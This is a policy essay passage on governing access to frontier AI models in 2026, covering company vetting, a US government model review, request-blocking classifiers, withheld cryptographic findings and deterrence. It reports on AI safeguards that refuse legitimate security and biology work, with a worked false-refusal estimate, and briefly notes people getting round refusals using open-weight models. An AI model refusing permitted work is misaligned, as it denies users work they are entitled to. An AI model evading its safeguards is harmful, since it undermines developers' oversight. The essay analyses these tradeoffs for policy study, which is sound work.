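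In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to the model. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. But it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so with access were about a thousandth of that number. A small hospital without access could benefit from Microsoft's repairs to Windows but could not use the model to check its own badly configured network.

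Price can also keep people out. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens of output. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers who could not afford that. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the start. It later set up a fund with $35 million in credits, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

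A rival can undermine one company's vetting by selling a similar model to everybody. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI planned to sell Sol widely, though with strong safeguards.

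The US government then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before release, the first time it had asked this of an American company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got the model at first, and the government approved each one (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the users, defenders and foreign partners who need them. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the public waited about twelve days for GPT-5.6 and could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

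Foreigners had more reason to complain. The first companies to get GPT-5.6 appeared to be American, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos and Cisco kept their access to Mythos Preview during the June order against Anthropic, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was shut out. An ally will find it hard to plan its defences around a model if an American official can revoke its access.

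Company-run vetting has still lasted longer than the broader restrictions. The diffusion rule lasted four months and the June order eighteen days, while Anthropic has vetted users of its Mythos models since April and keeps admitting more. In October it replaced invitations with a programme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetting probably lasts because most people never notice it, since they can use Fable instead.

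### The voluntary US review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary government review of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may then let the government examine it before release.

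The government can have the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The review won't necessarily delay public release by the full 30 days, because a company can submit a model while still testing it. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the limited launch.

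The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are very different, also calls it an involuntary system of approval. They have a good case, since companies now know what might happen if they refuse a request. But the government is known to have delayed only one model's launch, that of GPT-5.6, and the delay was short, so the burden on ordinary users has been small so far.

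Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. The group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore don't know exactly which models the review covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a gap Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

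Keeping the review rules secret favours the companies that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the rules, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give his own party early access before an election. The think tank offers no evidence that either has happened, but a secret process would make such favouritism hard to detect. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

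The review applies only to closed models. Two people at the August meeting said the administration did not plan to test open-weight models for now, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). This spares many civilian users and small developers, but it also leaves out the models that attackers can most easily run without supervision. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Washington could not make their developers wait even if the review covered them.

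A short review might last because the largest companies do not oppose testing in principle. Gao reports that Anthropic wants mandatory tests and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI prefers a single national standard, and Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia object mainly to early limits on open models. Encryption companies, by contrast, campaigned to end the controls on their products.

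Foreign customers have little say in these restrictions. The law firm HSF Kramer advises businesses to prepare for suddenly losing access to American models, and notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreigners, the government could block only them next time. That restriction would cause less disruption at home and be easier to keep up, but it would also give other countries a stronger reason to build sovereign AI.

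### Blocking dangerous requests

A developer can also sell a model to everybody but stop it from helping with certain tasks. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, and separate classifiers check its answers as it generates them. In higher-risk cases, the system pauses while a larger model checks the conversation, then releases or withholds the answer. OpenAI can also review an account's other conversations, because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question about a software flaw.

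Fable 5 sends many blocked requests, such as those about certain hacking or biology topics, to the older Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). If Opus 4.8 answers, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

This design preserves most of the civilian benefit, and people in Berlin and Boston can get the same product. But it burdens people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that Fable's safeguards were deliberately cautious at launch and would divert some honest security work. OpenAI gave a similar warning about GPT-5.6. Bernardi and colleagues call this the "use-misuse tradeoff". A filter that blocks questions about viruses may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and people trying to cure diseases.

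Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly blocking half a per cent of the rest. It stops 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 500 harmless requests for each malicious one. OpenAI's announcement does not state how often its safeguards block harmless requests.

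The burden is also uneven, since a security researcher might get several false refusals a day while an accountant may never get one. Developers can reduce this problem by loosening safeguards for people they have vetted, as Anthropic does for security teams and life scientists. But researchers who work alone or for little-known laboratories may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

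Open-weight models weaken this design because both attackers and frustrated defenders can use them to avoid the safeguards. Hugging Face's staff did so when commercial models refused to analyse an attack. Closed-model safeguards also need constant repair. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search for ways round its own protections, and it expected people to find more. Use-specific blocking can probably last for years as a general practice, though individual safeguards may not.

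### Withholding a discovery

A fact that a model discovers can itself be dangerous. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately. They told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

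Withholding the discovery takes no existing product away from anyone. Most people only need to install software that uses the newer standards, which they can do without knowing how the attack works. Both companies now plan to make their own switch earlier, in the first half of 2027. Those who lose most are outside cryptographers, who can't check the result or work out how far it extends, and organisations that have to decide which old systems to replace first.

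Secrecy can't protect the old algorithms for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so another developer may find them too, and the announcement gives others a reason to look. Secrecy therefore provides a kind of adaptation buffer, and its value depends on how many organisations change their encryption before someone else makes the discovery. Messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded are a harder problem, because new software can't protect them.

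The United States treated at least one ally better than it had in June. It briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). Allies can accept a secret more easily if their own experts have seen enough to judge the danger.

### Benefits in exchange for restraint

Some proposals would repeat the nuclear bargain, in which countries gave up weapons and expected civilian technology in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an international agency that would set safety rules and share the benefits of AI. Under a separate chip agreement, only countries whose rules met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

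Belfield thinks AI chips could be easier to control than many nuclear goods. Each type of item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work. His plan depends on leading models continuing to need ever more computing power. He concedes it would be much less attractive if developers could use fewer chips because of better algorithms, or could spread training across many small sites.

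The nuclear bargain also depended on reactor fuel being useful to share but still far from a weapon. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series Hatz co-wrote, points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. Nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe, either.

Several ways of supplying AI partly resemble supplying reactor fuel, in that they provide civilian benefits while limiting the danger, but each has a drawback. A specialised model that forecasts floods or identifies crop diseases is useful and would not help much with a cyberattack, but it can't write software or answer a student's questions. An older general model can do both, and a year of public use will have exposed many of its dangers, but it lacks the newest capabilities, which many governments want. Supplying a general model over the internet, with safeguards, preserves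 more of the benefit but leaves the customer dependent on the supplier.

Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" as another approach. Countries or companies agree in advance to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. This restricts nobody until there is evidence of danger. But the parties have to agree on the tests, and a developer afraid of falling behind has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor.

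Countries outside the leading group have mostly asked for their own AI capacity and a reliable supply. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. That September an advisory body to the UN secretary-general proposed a global fund to give poorer countries computing power, data and training. Foreign leaders' complaints about the June 2026 cutoff were largely about reliable supply.

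These requests do not match the proposed bargain well. The UN proposals do not make help conditional on restraint, while Belfield's plan would make a country's chip supply depend on meeting other people's standards. A government that wants sovereign AI may see that as the dependence it is trying to escape. Mallaby's offer of a kill switch for partner countries comes closer to what such governments want, because it would give them some control over a model they had not built.

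No AI bargain of this kind has yet been tried on a scale large enough to test it. The nuclear record suggests that suppliers would have to deliver the benefits early, which the United States failed to do after 1978. The United States and China are also competing to lead in AI, so each will find it hard to convince others that it would slow down for safety or keep sharing a technology that had become a large military advantage.

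### Punishing harmful use

Governments can also regulate conduct instead of possession. Hacking a hospital is illegal whether the attacker uses a frontier model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. The June executive order included a rule of this sort, directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

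Rules on conduct are easier to maintain than any restriction on who can have a model. They place almost no burden on law-abiding users, and a criminal can't escape them by switching to a substitute. They don't require anyone to tell civilian models from military ones. Allies keep their access, though they have to cooperate on investigations and extradition.

Rules between governments can work similarly. The superpowers never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons, but in 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive missile tests against satellites. Later that year, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on other countries to do the same. Radar can track the debris from such a test, so countries can detect a violation without inspecting spacecraft. Russia and China voted against the resolution, which does not stop any country from keeping the weapons.

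A misused AI model may leave much less evidence. Investigators have to trace an attack to a person, and the suspect may live in a country that won't extradite them. Punishment also does little to deter people who expect to die, or a company whose AI system causes harm that nobody intended. A government can make developers pay for such accidents, which gives them a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

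Imperfect deterrence is still valuable against frequent crimes that each do limited damage. If the threat of prison stops 90 per cent of equally damaging frauds, it prevents 90 per cent of the loss. Suppose instead that 100 groups a year would try to start a pandemic, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. Without deterrence, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 63 per cent a year. If punishment deterred 90 of the groups each year, the annual chance would fall to just under 10 per cent, but the chance over ten years would still be about 63 per cent, and arresting the culprits afterwards would not undo the pandemic.
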